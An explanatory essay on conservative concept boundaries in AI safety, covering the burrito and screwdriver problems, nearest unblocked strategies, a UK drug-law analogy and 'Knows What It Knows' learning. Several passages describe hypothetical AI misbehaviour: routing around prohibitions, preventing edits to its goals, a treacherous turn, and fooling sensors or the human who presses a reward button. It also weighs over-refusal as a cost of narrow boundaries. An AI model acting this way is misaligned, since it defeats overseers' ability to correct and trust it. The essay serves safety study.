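# Conservative concept boundaries: should an AI withhold a label from unfamiliar cases?

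## What a conservative concept is

A conservative concept is a category that a machine-learning system draws as narrowly as it can around the examples people have approved, while keeping the rule behind it simple enough to admit something new. The idea comes from AI safety research. Nobody can define "a good meal" or "an acceptable plan" exactly, so an AI that works for people has to learn such categories from examples, and it will eventually encounter or think up a case unlike all of them. The conservative approach is to exclude that case from the category. The two main alternatives are to ask a person and to trust the AI to learn which cases the label covers.

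A "concept" here is a rule that sorts cases into those a label covers and those it does not. The essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* takes this technical sense from machine learning.

### Simple rules and narrow rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. He introduces the idea with a guessing game in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Someone thinks of a category of numbers and answers questions about which numbers belong to it. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong, but 4, 14 and 28 do not. Yudkowsky lists four rules that fit these answers.

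| Rule | Further numbers it admits |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, −1 and 9^999 among them |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15 and 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7, 11 and 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | None |

All four rules get all seven answers right, so a learner needs another way to choose between them. It could prefer simple rules, which take little to state, or narrow rules, which few things satisfy, but these preferences favor different rules. A learner that considered only simplicity would choose the odd numbers, and would then accept 9^999 after seeing only four examples, all below twenty. If it considered only narrowness, it would choose the bare list of those four examples, which wouldn't help it find a fifth member.

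The two middle rules are conservative concepts. Each is short, admits only a few numbers that nobody asked about, and stays within the range of the approved examples. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, defines a conservative concept as one with a relatively simple boundary that classifies as few things as possible as positive. We can't yet say which of the two middle rules is better. That would require either a rate for trading length against breadth or a probability for each rule.

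The number 9 is odd, like the four approved numbers, but it is not prime, and the seven questions included no odd number that is not prime. This makes 9 a novel case, meaning one that differs from every example in some respect whose importance the examples do not settle. If the intended category was the primes, a learner that accepts 9 has made a false positive by giving the label to something that should not have it. If the intended category was the odd numbers, a learner that rejects 9 has made a false negative. Conservatism means tolerating more false negatives to get fewer false positives.

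Commenters on the Arbital article wondered whether that is all there is to it. Perhaps a conservative concept is just what an ordinary classifier learns under a heavy penalty for false positives. One of them proposed training it to minimise roughly this:

loss = 100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (complexity of the rule)

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much simplicity counts, and the false positive rate counts a hundred times as much as the false negative rate. In the number game, if both rates are measured on the seven answered numbers, they are zero for all four rules. The factor of 100 then has no effect, only the complexity term separates the rules, and "all odd numbers" wins. The reply in the comments raised a similar problem: every classifier tries to avoid false positives, and the training data may be ambiguous in ways that nobody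 knows about. To be conservative, a learner has to penalize a rule for how many unlabelled cases it covers.

### Sorting things and making things

Accepting 9^999 does little harm if that number never comes up. A program that sorts objects as they arrive seldom errs at the far edge of a category because it seldom receives anything from there. The risk is greater when a system has to make something the label covers and searches for the best candidate. The search includes objects that have never existed and picks by score, so it may return a mislabelled object that would turn up only once in a billion sorted objects. Optimisation pressure is the usual name for how hard a system searches for the case that scores highest on its objective, and errors at the far edge matter more as that pressure increases.

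*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the point with an imaginary system that receives 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things, and is then told to make screwdrivers. People want it to make a pretty average one, but the simplest description of a screwdriver may also cover extremely tiny ones, which may be cheaper and easier to produce. The narrowest possible concept also fails. A system that recognised only the 10,000 originals might report that it cannot make a screwdriver, because it cannot copy any of them to the precision of its scans.

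Taylor and colleagues explain why ordinary training gives little protection here. A classifier does well when the negative examples in its training resemble the ones it will encounter in use. But when a system searches for whatever its classifier rates most highly, the negatives that matter are strange edge cases, which are rare in the training set.

They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general mechanism. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. Russell likens this to the story of King Midas. In the screwdriver case, suppose the learned rule covers shape but not size. If a smaller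 screwdriver saves even a little steel, the system will make it as small as it can.

An older example comes from a very early proposal to give an AI good goals by training it on smiling faces as examples of the outcomes it should bring about. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful system might turn all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley-faces, because a simple concept of a smiling face may well cover them and the same matter makes far more smiley-faces than people. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky had in mind, answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that even basic neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley-face from a human face. Yudkowsky returned to the exchange in *Magical Categories*.

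Hibbard is right that networks can learn to tell human smiles from molecular faces, but that ability doesn't determine which of them the label "smile" covers. A system could recognize that a molecular face is unusual even if its training set of human smiles and frowns contained nothing to show whether unusual faces count. A conservative concept supplies a default by including only smiles on actual human heads whose owners feel pleasure, because the approved examples had those features.

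### The burrito problem

Unsafe food can look the same as safe food. In the burrito problem, an AI is shown five burritos and five other things, and must then make a real burrito that is safe to eat. The new burrito will not match any of the five molecule for molecule, so the AI's concept of a burrito must allow some variation, but not so much that it accepts botulinum toxin as an ingredient. If none of the five non-burritos contained the toxin, the simplest rule that fits the examples may not exclude it.

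If developers add a burrito containing botulinum to the negative examples, the AI may learn to avoid botulinum but still permit ricin. If they add one containing ricin, it may still permit radioactive iodine-131. This approach amounts to a forbidden list, which allows everything not listed. When a prohibition blocks one option, a search turns to the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the most similar option the prohibition doesn't cover.

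A conservative concept is closer to a permitted list, except that it also allows things similar to the listed items. Its appeal is that it relies on positive examples, so nobody has to think of ricin in order to exclude it. It is enough that the five approved burritos happened to contain none and that the sixth is close to them. This depends on what counts as close. The rule has to preserve the absence of ricin while letting the number of beans vary, and the five burritos alone don't show which of their shared features matter.

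In *To me, the most natural way*, Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, thought it more natural for the AI to form a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean, and then make the thing most likely to be one. Yudkowsky doubted that this was equivalent to learning a narrow concept. Suppose the approved burritos were fresh and the rejected ones stale. A system that maximises the probability of the label might make a burrito fresher than any it has seen, while a narrow concept would exclude burritos much fresher than the approved ones. He conceded that a learner that considered enough hypotheses, including the hypothesis that a burrito can be too fresh, might turn out conservative without being designed to be.

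### Drawing the boundary around causes

An AI has no direct access to the objects it classifies. When a teacher holds a strawberry up to a webcam, the AI receives a pattern of pixels, as Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*. A poisoned burrito and a wholesome one can produce identical images, so even a tight boundary around images that includes one will include the other. The AI has to draw the boundary around the objects that, according to its model of the world, cause the images.

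Taylor and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their screwdriver example by assuming detailed three-dimensional scans, and they discuss it separately in an example about a sandwich. People train a system to put food in a room, and they detect the food with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is there. The system could instead put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, place a rock of the right weight on the scale, and trick the person into pressing the button. For the moment, the data would look the same as if real food had arrived.

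Something similar reportedly happened with a real robot. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, Christiano recalled a conversation with the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn about a robot that had to put a block into a slot. It placed the block far from the slot, but in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. Christiano thought the researchers then fixed the problem by giving the system data on the positions of the robot's joints. So a system doesn't need to be very intelligent to fail this way. The fix is less reassuring because it only adds another sensor, and Taylor and colleagues doubt that increasingly elaborate sensors will work against highly capable systems.

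### From objects to plans

An AI with a sound concept of a burrito could still make one in an alarming way, so the same idea applies to methods. A conservative plan is one whose steps resemble those of plans people have already approved. Other things being equal, a conservative planner buys ingredients from a shop and cooks them rather than building nanomachinery to construct the burrito, since cooking is how burritos are usually made. The other standard illustration is a video game in which the AI watches human players run around, then gets control of an agent that can fly and has to move a box to the end of a room. A plan that keeps the agent on the ground, as the players were, is conservative.

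The restriction is useful when some other safeguard fails. Suppose the designers have told an AI to keep its impact on the world low, but their measure of impact has a loophole that lets through a plan to turn all available matter into pink cars. One step of that plan is to take stars apart. No approved plan contains anything similar, so the step does not go ahead automatically, even though nobody thought to forbid it. The restriction also applies to steps that would presumably hurt nobody, such as flying across a room, but Yudkowsky says that the point is not to cripple the AI. If an unprecedented step is the best one available, as when a nanomachine could make the burrito with fewer side effects than any kitchen, the AI can flag the step and ask the user about it.

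Neither kind of conservatism fixes a badly chosen goal. According to Yudkowsky, a conservative planner told to produce smiles would use existing drugs such as heroin rather than invent new ones, and would breed humans through pregnancy rather than make synthetic living heads. He considers this closer to what anyone wanted than a universe of molecular smiley-faces, which is true but a low standard.

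### Where the proposal comes from

The burrito first appeared in a forum post by Jessica Taylor, the screwdriver paper's lead author, which the GreaterWrong archive dates to 28 April 2015. The post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples* (Taylor, 2015), imagines a nanofactory that prints burritos from files giving the exact arrangement of their atoms. Taylor reasons that training data mark out a domain within which people can judge confidently, with edge cases outside it, and that positive examples alone might be enough to find that domain. Yudkowsky's list of open problems followed in March 2016, and in July MIRI announced the research agenda that contains the screwdrivers, with conservative concepts as one of its eight topics. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning from positive examples alone is still an active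 theoretical problem.

None of these authors claimed to have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what people intend. They had in mind a limited-task AI, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes as one that follows human orders of limited scope, each achievable with bounded effort. Yudkowsky's stock example is an AI that people could safely ask to paint every car on Earth pink. He offers conservatism as "one component among others" for such a system, and MIRI likewise hoped to combine its eight lines of research in a single system.

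The closest rival was one of the other seven. The announcement, MIRI's *New paper*, compares the two through a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and has to decide whether to cook the cat. The rival design detects that the answer to "Are cats food?" is unclear and consults a human operator. This is abstention, answering "I do not know" instead of giving or withholding the label, and it reduces coverage, the share of cases that the system decides for itself. The conservative robot assumes without asking that cats are not food, because a cook that recognises too few foods is safer than one that recognises too many. It risks over-refusal, declining requests or plans that were acceptable, and without an operator to consult it may never find out which ones. MIRI added that it was still unclear how to formalise this kind of reasoning.

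## The case for permitting only what resembles approved examples

A narrow boundary excludes many things that would have been fine, so its defenders have to show that a wider one is worse. The obvious wider rule is to let an AI do whatever best serves its objective, and to add a prohibition whenever people discover something bad. Yudkowsky argues that this patching never ends, because when the best option is prohibited, the AI's search usually settles on the most similar option still allowed.

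### How a search gets past a prohibition

Suppose an AI ranks its options by an objective U, and its designers dislike the top-ranked option, X. They add a penalty P that they think covers everything bad about X, and the AI now ranks its options by U and P together. But U hasn't changed, and whatever made X score well probably makes similar options score well too. If P doesn't cover one of these, X′, then X′ is likely to rank first next.

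Some invented scores show why the designers rarely get what they hoped for. Suppose giving people heroin scores 100 for happiness, giving them cocaine scores 95 and telling them jokes scores 40. If the designers penalize heroin by 100, its score drops to 0 and cocaine becomes the top option, not the jokes they wanted.

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who give an AI the goal of human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers more options, and the programmers add a new penalty for each bad plan.

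| Plan that now scores highest | Penalty the programmers add |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI administering heroin |
| Give them cocaine | The AI administering any drug on the current schedule of prohibited drugs |
| Research a new happiness drug that is not on the schedule | The AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Machines in general forcibly administering heroin |
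| Pay humans to administer heroin | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will, with room left for psychiatric hospitals |
| Run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin | AIs persuading humans to use drugs |
| Alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates | None, because the AI can now prevent edits to its goals |

Round i starts with an objective Uᵢ whose best attainable option, Xᵢ, is bad. The programmers add a penalty Pᵢ to get a new objective, Uᵢ₊₁, and the AI's behaviour looks acceptable again. When the AI's range of options next expands, the best option under Uᵢ₊₁ is Xᵢ₊₁, which differs from Xᵢ only as much as it must to avoid Pᵢ. Until then, the patch looks like a success. In the story, for example, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage after the sixth penalty. This is a large part of why Yudkowsky worries about developers whose incentive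 is to remove the visible faults from today's system.

The conditions in the story favour the programmers. They notice each of the first six plans in time, and the AI neither deceives them nor stops them from editing it. Yudkowsky accepts that even the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept checking novel plans with its users and kept letting them change its goals. But he wouldn't want to start from "maximise happiness, but not by these methods" and depend on those safeguards.

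### When to expect it

Yudkowsky predicts this pattern only under three conditions. The system must be searching for ways to reach a goal, so that it may find another when one is blocked. The domain must be rich, meaning that X has too many near neighbours for anyone to be sure of having described them all. And people must lack an exact specification of what they value in that domain.

A ban on playing the center works in tic-tac-toe because a programmer can inspect every square and confirm that no other square works almost like the center. Nobody can inspect every possibility in chess, but winning is exactly defined, so programmers don't need to keep patching the program's definition of good play. Yudkowsky does, however, imagine a very early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that, it might well start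 moving the queen to the left edge.

Eurisko, an old program written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, generated strategies for a naval wargame. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, says that people patched Eurisko several times and that it found a nearby unblocked strategy each time. The patches were changes to the rules of the game. This is a second-hand account of one program, but it suggests that a system that searches doesn't have to be very intelligent to find its way around patches.

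### Why more prohibitions don't finish the list

Armstrong's post develops the hope that an AI able to plan an advertising campaign for heroin might also see what its programmers keep objecting to. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the owner adds prohibitions for red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong proposes that the robot should treat these prohibitions as examples and work out what general behaviour they are meant to prevent, which is presumably breaking vases.

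Armstrong then poses a much harder task. Suppose the patches forbid breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying orders from a drunk human. He leaves open whether an AI could infer from these that it shouldn't imprison small children, and he worries that the AI might learn to manipulate the human instead.

Yudkowsky argues that although "poisonous" is one word to a person, the set of molecules that are not poisonous has an extremely complicated shape. Similarly, "Do X, only not weird low-value X" sounds like a simple instruction because human minds have already compressed many considerations into "low-value". If designers could convey all those considerations to an AI, they would need only that instruction, not a list of prohibitions. Otherwise, a set of examples labelled "not this" is unlikely to cover every dimension that matters, even if designers keep adding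 poisoned burritos to it.

One commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that neural networks tend to learn the simpler of two rules that fit their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another replied that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest hypothesis that fits will often be that reward comes from the button, and a system that learned this would have reason to try to control the button. Armstrong later wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post.

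His objection holds against the strict claim that patches never generalise. The vases are a plausible case of generalisation, and a commenter noted that a child whose grandfather yells at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other vases. But to get from vases and cats to imprisoned children, the AI must work out what all the prohibitions have in common, which is most of what people care about. An AI that could do this reliably would have little need for a narrow boundary either.

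### What a permitted list changes

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should choose from conservative categories of approved strategies and goals, rather than from everything conceivable minus some forbidden regions. A permitted list excludes new options by default, whereas a forbidden list leaves them available until somebody bans them, so each gain in capability adds options that nobody has examined.

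The designers' job also becomes more manageable, because they only have to find some acceptable examples and check them. Burritos, for example, are something people have eaten safely for a long time.

This argument assumes that the approved examples are themselves safe. The hope in Arbital's article on conservatism is to rely on positive examples "which happen not to be poisonous or have any other problems". If they do have problems, a narrow boundary offers no protection. Suppose all five approved burritos contained flour with an undetected, slow-acting toxin. A rule that stayed close to those burritos would reproduce the toxin, and might even require it. If only one of the five contained it, any rule that covered all five would still have to allow it. So people have to judge the approved cases well, even though they needn't foresee the others.

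### Three failures that narrowness is meant to prevent

Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme one that people would barely count as what they asked for. In Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron. If the objective rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the AI floods the workplace. If its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build other machines that do the moving. They could instead cap the objective, so that a full cauldron scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The AI might still flood the room, because machines that keep refilling the cauldron raise the chance that it is full from 99.9% to 99.99%. A conservative AI would reject the plan to build machines because it resembles nothing in the approved examples, in which people carry over a few buckets and stop.

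An "unforeseen maximum" is a case in which the designers failed to think of the best option. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should seek to improve its compression of its sensory data, which he expected to lead it to science and art. In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would do better to build a device that encrypts long, regular streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and would then compress to almost nothing.

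In the notation of Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, the designer considers a set of options Π_N and correctly picks out π₁ as the best of them. The AI searches a set Π_M, which also contains an option π₀ with a higher expected score:

E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]

The designer never thought of π₀, possibly because people tend to look for good and normal ways to achieve a goal. A conservative boundary shrinks Π_M until it contains little besides π₁ and things like it.

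A context disaster happens when an AI that behaves well during development stops doing so once it has more options. Arbital's *Context disaster* describes an AI trained to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do that only by performing its tasks well. It then gains control of some simple robots and discovers tickling. The programmers block tickling but not the underlying tendency, and the AI later learns about heroin. Testing the weak system could not have ruled this out, because samples from one set of options give no statistical guarantee about a different set. A conservative AI might keep using methods like the approved ones even after many new kinds of plans became possible, so its behavior would stay close to what had been tested.

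A narrow boundary protects less against another kind of context disaster, the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves as its programmers wish only until it can safely stop doing so. Its good behaviour in testing would then be part of a plan, and some of the approved examples might be steps in it. The argument for a narrow boundary also assumes that everything inside it is safe, but a strong enough search may find a dangerous case there too.

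### Would anyone build such a system?

Christiano agreed that maximising an objective while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", and so he doubted that anyone would do it. In his comments on Arbital's article, he treats the endless patching as an argument against designs that pursue an explicit, directly defined goal. He expected reasonable people to work on designs that avoid the problem or fail for subtler reasons. An AI researcher who dismisses the problem may be assuming that advanced systems won't have explicit goals of that sort.

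Yudkowsky tried to trace the disagreement to whether advanced AIs will maximize anything over a rich space of options, and he thought they would. Christiano at the time preferred an alternative called an approval-directed agent, which takes the actions a human overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that such agents would also turn out to maximize something over a rich space of options once someone specified their design in more detail.

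That reply is only a prediction, and Arbital's discussion of the cauldron contains a stronger reply. Suppose designers build an AI that doesn't maximise and accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. A plan that floods the room still passes. If a subroutine that proposes plans happens to favour whichever takes the least disk space, and the flooding plan is simpler to write down, the AI may flood the room. The designers didn't intend to build a maximiser, but one stage of the process ranked its candidates and kept the top one. This example shows how the problem could arise in Christiano's designs, but not that it is likely to. Given his objection, the case for conservatism therefore depends on how much searching future systems do.

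### A test case in drug law

Legislators also choose between the two kinds of list. Yudkowsky cites human law to support his argument, though he grants that people are poor analogies for mathematical algorithms. When a law bans a profitable practice and businesses expect no penalty as long as they obey its letter, they often switch to a similar practice that narrowly avoids the ban. In British drug law, Parliament relied for decades on a forbidden list and then added something close to a permitted one.

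The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls particular drugs and groups of related drugs. An advisory council assesses the harms of uncontrolled drugs, and ministers decide whether to add them. Manufacturers could respond to each addition by selling a drug with a slightly different chemical make-up as a "legal high". In 2014, European countries reported 101 newly identified substances, about two a week. Mike Penning, then policing minister, promised in 2015 that a new law would end this "game of cat and mouse", according to Left Foot Forward's *Remember ministers said a blanket ban on anything psychoactive* (2018).

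The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since 26 May 2016, bans the production, supply and import of any psychoactive substance for human consumption unless it is exempt. The exemptions cover medicines, alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, caffeine, food and drugs controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Sellers can no longer evade the law by altering a molecule, because the ban already covers new psychoactive substances.

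The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compares the periods before and after the change. All figures except those in the last row are for what the Home Office calls new psychoactive substances.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the past year, ages 16–59, England and Wales | 0.7% (2015/16) | 0.4% (2016/17) |
| Use in the past year, ages 16–24, England and Wales | 2.6% (2015/16) | 1.2% (2016/17) |
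| Telephone enquiries to the National Poisons Information Service | 464 (year to May 2016) | 143 (year to May 2017) |
| Related deaths, England and Wales | 42 (year to April 2016) | 30 (year to April 2017) |
| Related deaths, Scotland | 125 (year to April 2016) | 304 (year to April 2017) |
| Scottish prisoners who reported use in prison | 11% (2015) | 18% (2017) |
| Newly identified substances in the UK | 8 (2015/16) | 8 (2016/17) |
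| Nitrous oxide use in the past year, ages 16–59, England and Wales | 2.3% (2013/14) | 2.4% (2016/17) |

Open sale of these drugs nearly disappeared. Within six months, police forces counted 31 specialist shops that had closed and 332 retailers that had stopped selling them. The National Crime Agency had identified 104 British websites that sold the drugs. Of these, 19 were still active when the ban began, and only three of those remained active by August 2017. Another 17 had announced that they were moving to other EU countries, which is a close substitute for selling from Britain.

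The Home Office thinks the Act probably caused much of the fall in use among adults, since overall drug use did not fall at the same time. But the ban covered the whole country, so there was no control group. Poisons enquiries had also already dropped from 669 to 464 in the year before the Act, when police and trading standards officers were closing shops.

Street dealers took over much of the remaining trade. In Manchester, inspectors reported samples up to 700 times stronger than anything the shops had sold, although potency was rising worldwide. The increase in Scottish deaths came mainly from etizolam, a sedative implicated in 259 of the 304 deaths. Most of these deaths also involved other drugs, such as heroin or methadone. The fall in England and Wales involved too few deaths to establish a trend.

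The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims, but apparently had not ended the cycle of new drugs appearing as old ones were banned. Its evidence on that point is thin, since it consists of eight new substances a year from a changing set of samples. A Welsh testing project found 73 new psychoactive substances in circulation in the year after the ban, down from 128 the year before. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, a charity that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, interprets the same review as an admission of extensive failure. The Home Office and Transform disagree about how much the shop closures matter, but neither claims that new drugs stopped appearing.

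The Home Office suggests two reasons why they didn't. Other countries have their own drug laws, so a manufacturer who sells worldwide still gains by evading them. The 1971 Act also carries heavier penalties than the 2016 Act, so a dealer still faces a lighter sentence for selling a new drug that the 1971 Act doesn't cover. In England and Wales in 2017, custodial sentences for supplying a psychoactive substance under the 2016 Act averaged 8 months, compared with 45 months for supply and production offences involving the most serious class of drug.

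Later figures are hard to connect to the Act. The Office for National Statistics counted 5,565 drug-poisoning deaths registered in England and Wales in 2024, the most since records began in 1993, as The Independent reported. Deaths linked to nitazenes, a group of very potent synthetic opioids, rose from 52 to 195 in a year. The overall total covers all drugs, including heroin and cocaine, and around a fifth of registrations don't name the drugs involved, according to STV News' *Synthetic opioid deaths almost quadruple in England and Wales*. If the 1971 Act doesn't yet cover a new nitazene, the 2016 Act bans its sale by default. The spread of nitazenes is therefore better evidence that people are breaking the rule than that they have found a gap in it.

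### Disputes over the definition

Under the 2016 Act, a substance has a psychoactive effect if it affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Some defendants argued that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, wasn't psychoactive in the Act's sense, while others argued that it was a medicine and therefore exempt. In other cases, defendants disputed whether laboratory tests could prove that synthetic cannabinoids were psychoactive. The courts rejected all three arguments, and the Court of Appeal's rulings on nitrous oxide are binding.

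The medicine cases come closest to an attempt to exploit a permitted list. Hospitals use nitrous oxide, so the gas arguably belonged on the list. The Court of Appeal held that canisters did not count as medicinal products when their makers had not produced them for medical purposes and their sellers supplied them purely for recreation. Because the gas is the same in both settings, a rule based only on the gas would have had to permit both uses or neither. The court could distinguish them only by considering where the canisters came from and what they were for.

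### How far the comparison carries over

The Act's worst results are weak evidence about AI. Street dealers and prisoners broke the rule, and drug workers in Sheffield reported that many buyers and sellers of one banned drug thought it was still legal. But a conservative boundary inside an AI is part of how the system selects its plans, so if it works, the system never chooses a plan outside it. The shops' compliance is weak evidence too, because shopkeepers understood the ban and feared prosecution.

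The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 made "legal highs" harder to buy but did not remove demand for them. Drug workers reported that some vulnerable users went back to heroin or cannabis, though the Home Office could not say how many people had switched to other drugs. Restricting an AI to plans that resemble approved examples likewise does not change its objective, so it will still favor whichever permitted plan best serves that objective.

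Parliament also had an easier problem than an AI's designers do. It could name the property it cared about, and laboratories could test for it. It didn't have to define resemblance, because a new drug very similar to caffeine is still illegal unless an exemption covers it. A conservative AI has to accept a sixth burrito that isn't among its approved examples, so its designers have to say what counts as similar enough, without a court to settle hard cases afterwards.

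## The case for asking a person when the examples do not settle the label

An AI could ask a person about hard cases before labelling them, since it has no court to settle them afterwards. Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases. The system would accept those, reject the unambiguously negative ones, and ask a person about everything in between.

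An AI can apply the same idea to plans by flagging unusual steps for the user. In Arbital's article on conservatism, Yudkowsky presents this as an alternative to looking only for plans with few or no such steps. A commenter on the article thought machine-learning researchers would treat conservative concepts as a kind of ambiguity detection until someone gave them a more concrete proposal.

### Noticing that the examples are ambiguous

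Before a system can ask a person for help, it has to detect which cases call for it. Taylor and colleagues call this problem inductive ambiguity identification. The aim is to find cases whose label the training data leave open and to consult a person only about those.

In an old parable, an army neural network seemed able to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the pictures of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks from a cloudy one, and the network had learned to sort them by brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich has described a similar case that happened in his own laboratory. A classifier there identified bugs on microscope slides very accurately by the size of the bubbles in the slides, because the laboratory had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days.

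People want a classifier that detects that its training examples include no Soviet tanks under clouds and asks a person to label one. Ordinary confidence measures don't reliably detect such gaps. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that neural networks were notoriously overconfident. A method called conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that includes the right one about 95% of the time, provided that new cases arise in much the same way as old ones. Taylor and colleagues considered this guarantee too weak for situations where a single error could be highly undesirable.

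### "Knows What It Knows" learning

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set a stricter standard, usually called KWIK. A KWIK learner receives cases one at a time and must either label each correctly or answer "I don't know", after which it learns the true label. A single wrong label fails the whole run, and the probability of failure must stay below a level fixed in advance. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a limit.

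The learner has to meet this standard even if an adversary chooses the cases. This requirement suits an AI that searches for plans, because the search itself turns up strange cases.

The simplest KWIK algorithm starts with a list of every rule that the label might follow. If all the remaining rules give a new case the same label, the algorithm uses that label. If they disagree, it asks for the correct label and deletes every rule that got it wrong. Each question removes at least one rule, so a list of |H| rules needs at most |H| − 1 questions.

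Suppose a cooking robot knows that its owner will eat a burrito with up to a certain number of chillies, and that this limit is a whole number from 0 to 7. That gives eight candidate rules. The real limit is 5, and the owner always answers accurately.

| Chillies in the burrito | What the remaining rules imply | What the robot does | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | They disagree | Asks, and hears "yes" | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
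| 3 | All accept | Accepts without asking | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 6 | They disagree | Asks, and hears "no" | 4, 5 |
| 7 | All reject | Rejects without asking | 4, 5 |
| 5 | They disagree | Asks, and hears "yes" | 5 |

Three questions are enough here because each one halves the list of rules. But the robot doesn't choose which burritos come up. If the owner wants no chillies, and the burritos arrive with 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and then 1, each "no" removes only one rule. The robot then asks seven questions, the most it can need with eight rules.

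In Yudkowsky's number game, one of the four rules that fitted the answers was the bare list of approved numbers. No other number satisfies all four rules, so only the original examples are unambiguously positive. If we remove the bare list, 7, 11 and 17 become unambiguously positive too, and the concept becomes the primes from 3 to 19. Whoever chooses the candidate rules therefore decides how narrow the concept is at the start. A learner that can ask a person can test the bare list with one question about 7, which would either confirm or eliminate it.

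The set of candidate rules can be infinite. In an example from Li and colleagues, a traveller has to find the cheapest route through a network of roads. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of its three features, but the traveller doesn't know the weights. Suppose the traveller learns that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. The traveller can then work out that a road with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2, without knowing the second and third weights separately. The cost of (0, 0, 1) is still undetermined, so a KWIK learner marks it as unknown and goes to find out. A learner that fitted plausible weights to the same data might settle on 1, 1 and 1. It would then keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover one that costs 12.

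### The price of never being wrong

KWIK learners can need a very large number of questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) gives an example in which exactly one of 2ⁿ cases is positive. A KWIK learner may never make a mistake, so it can't safely answer "no" to a new case until it has found the positive one. It may therefore have to ask 2ⁿ − 1 questions, which is 1,048,575 when n is 20. A learner allowed one mistake can answer "no" to every case until it is wrong, and from then on it knows which case is positive.

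The learner that keeps answering "no" behaves just like a conservative AI, and its only error is a false negative, so conservatism looks much better than asking on this example. However, Sayedi and colleagues let the learner see the correct answer after every case, including the ones it rejects. An AI that turns down plans without consulting anyone doesn't find out which rejections were wrong.

They also show that allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of questions for any finite list H of rules. Suppose the learner may make one mistake. For each case, it goes with the majority of the remaining rules if fewer than √|H| rules are in the minority, and otherwise it asks. If the majority is wrong, only the rules in that small minority remain, and the learner then asks whenever two of them disagree. With k mistakes, a similar method needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) questions, and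 a refinement lowers the limit for one mistake to √(2|H|). For a list of 2²⁰ rules, about a million, these formulas give the following limits.

| Mistakes allowed | Most questions the learner can need |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | About 1,448 |
| 2 | About 305 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 20 | 0 |

The last row needs no questions because the learner can always go with the majority, and each mistake then at least halves the list.

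Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Refusing one good burrito does little harm, while serving one that contains botulinum toxin may kill someone. The general method treats the two mistakes alike, since it follows the majority of the rules whether they accept or reject. A designer who could tolerate a few false negatives but no false positives therefore couldn't rely on the figures in the table.

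### When the true rule is not on the list

All these figures assume that the true rule is among the candidates. The chilli robot's owner would presumably also refuse a burrito laced with ricin, but none of the eight rules mentions ricin. A poisoned burrito without chillies satisfies all eight, so the robot would serve it without asking. Li and colleagues require the limit on questions to hold even when the true rule is missing, but they don't then require the answers to be correct. A learner can therefore stop asking because its rules agree, even though they all omit the same thing.

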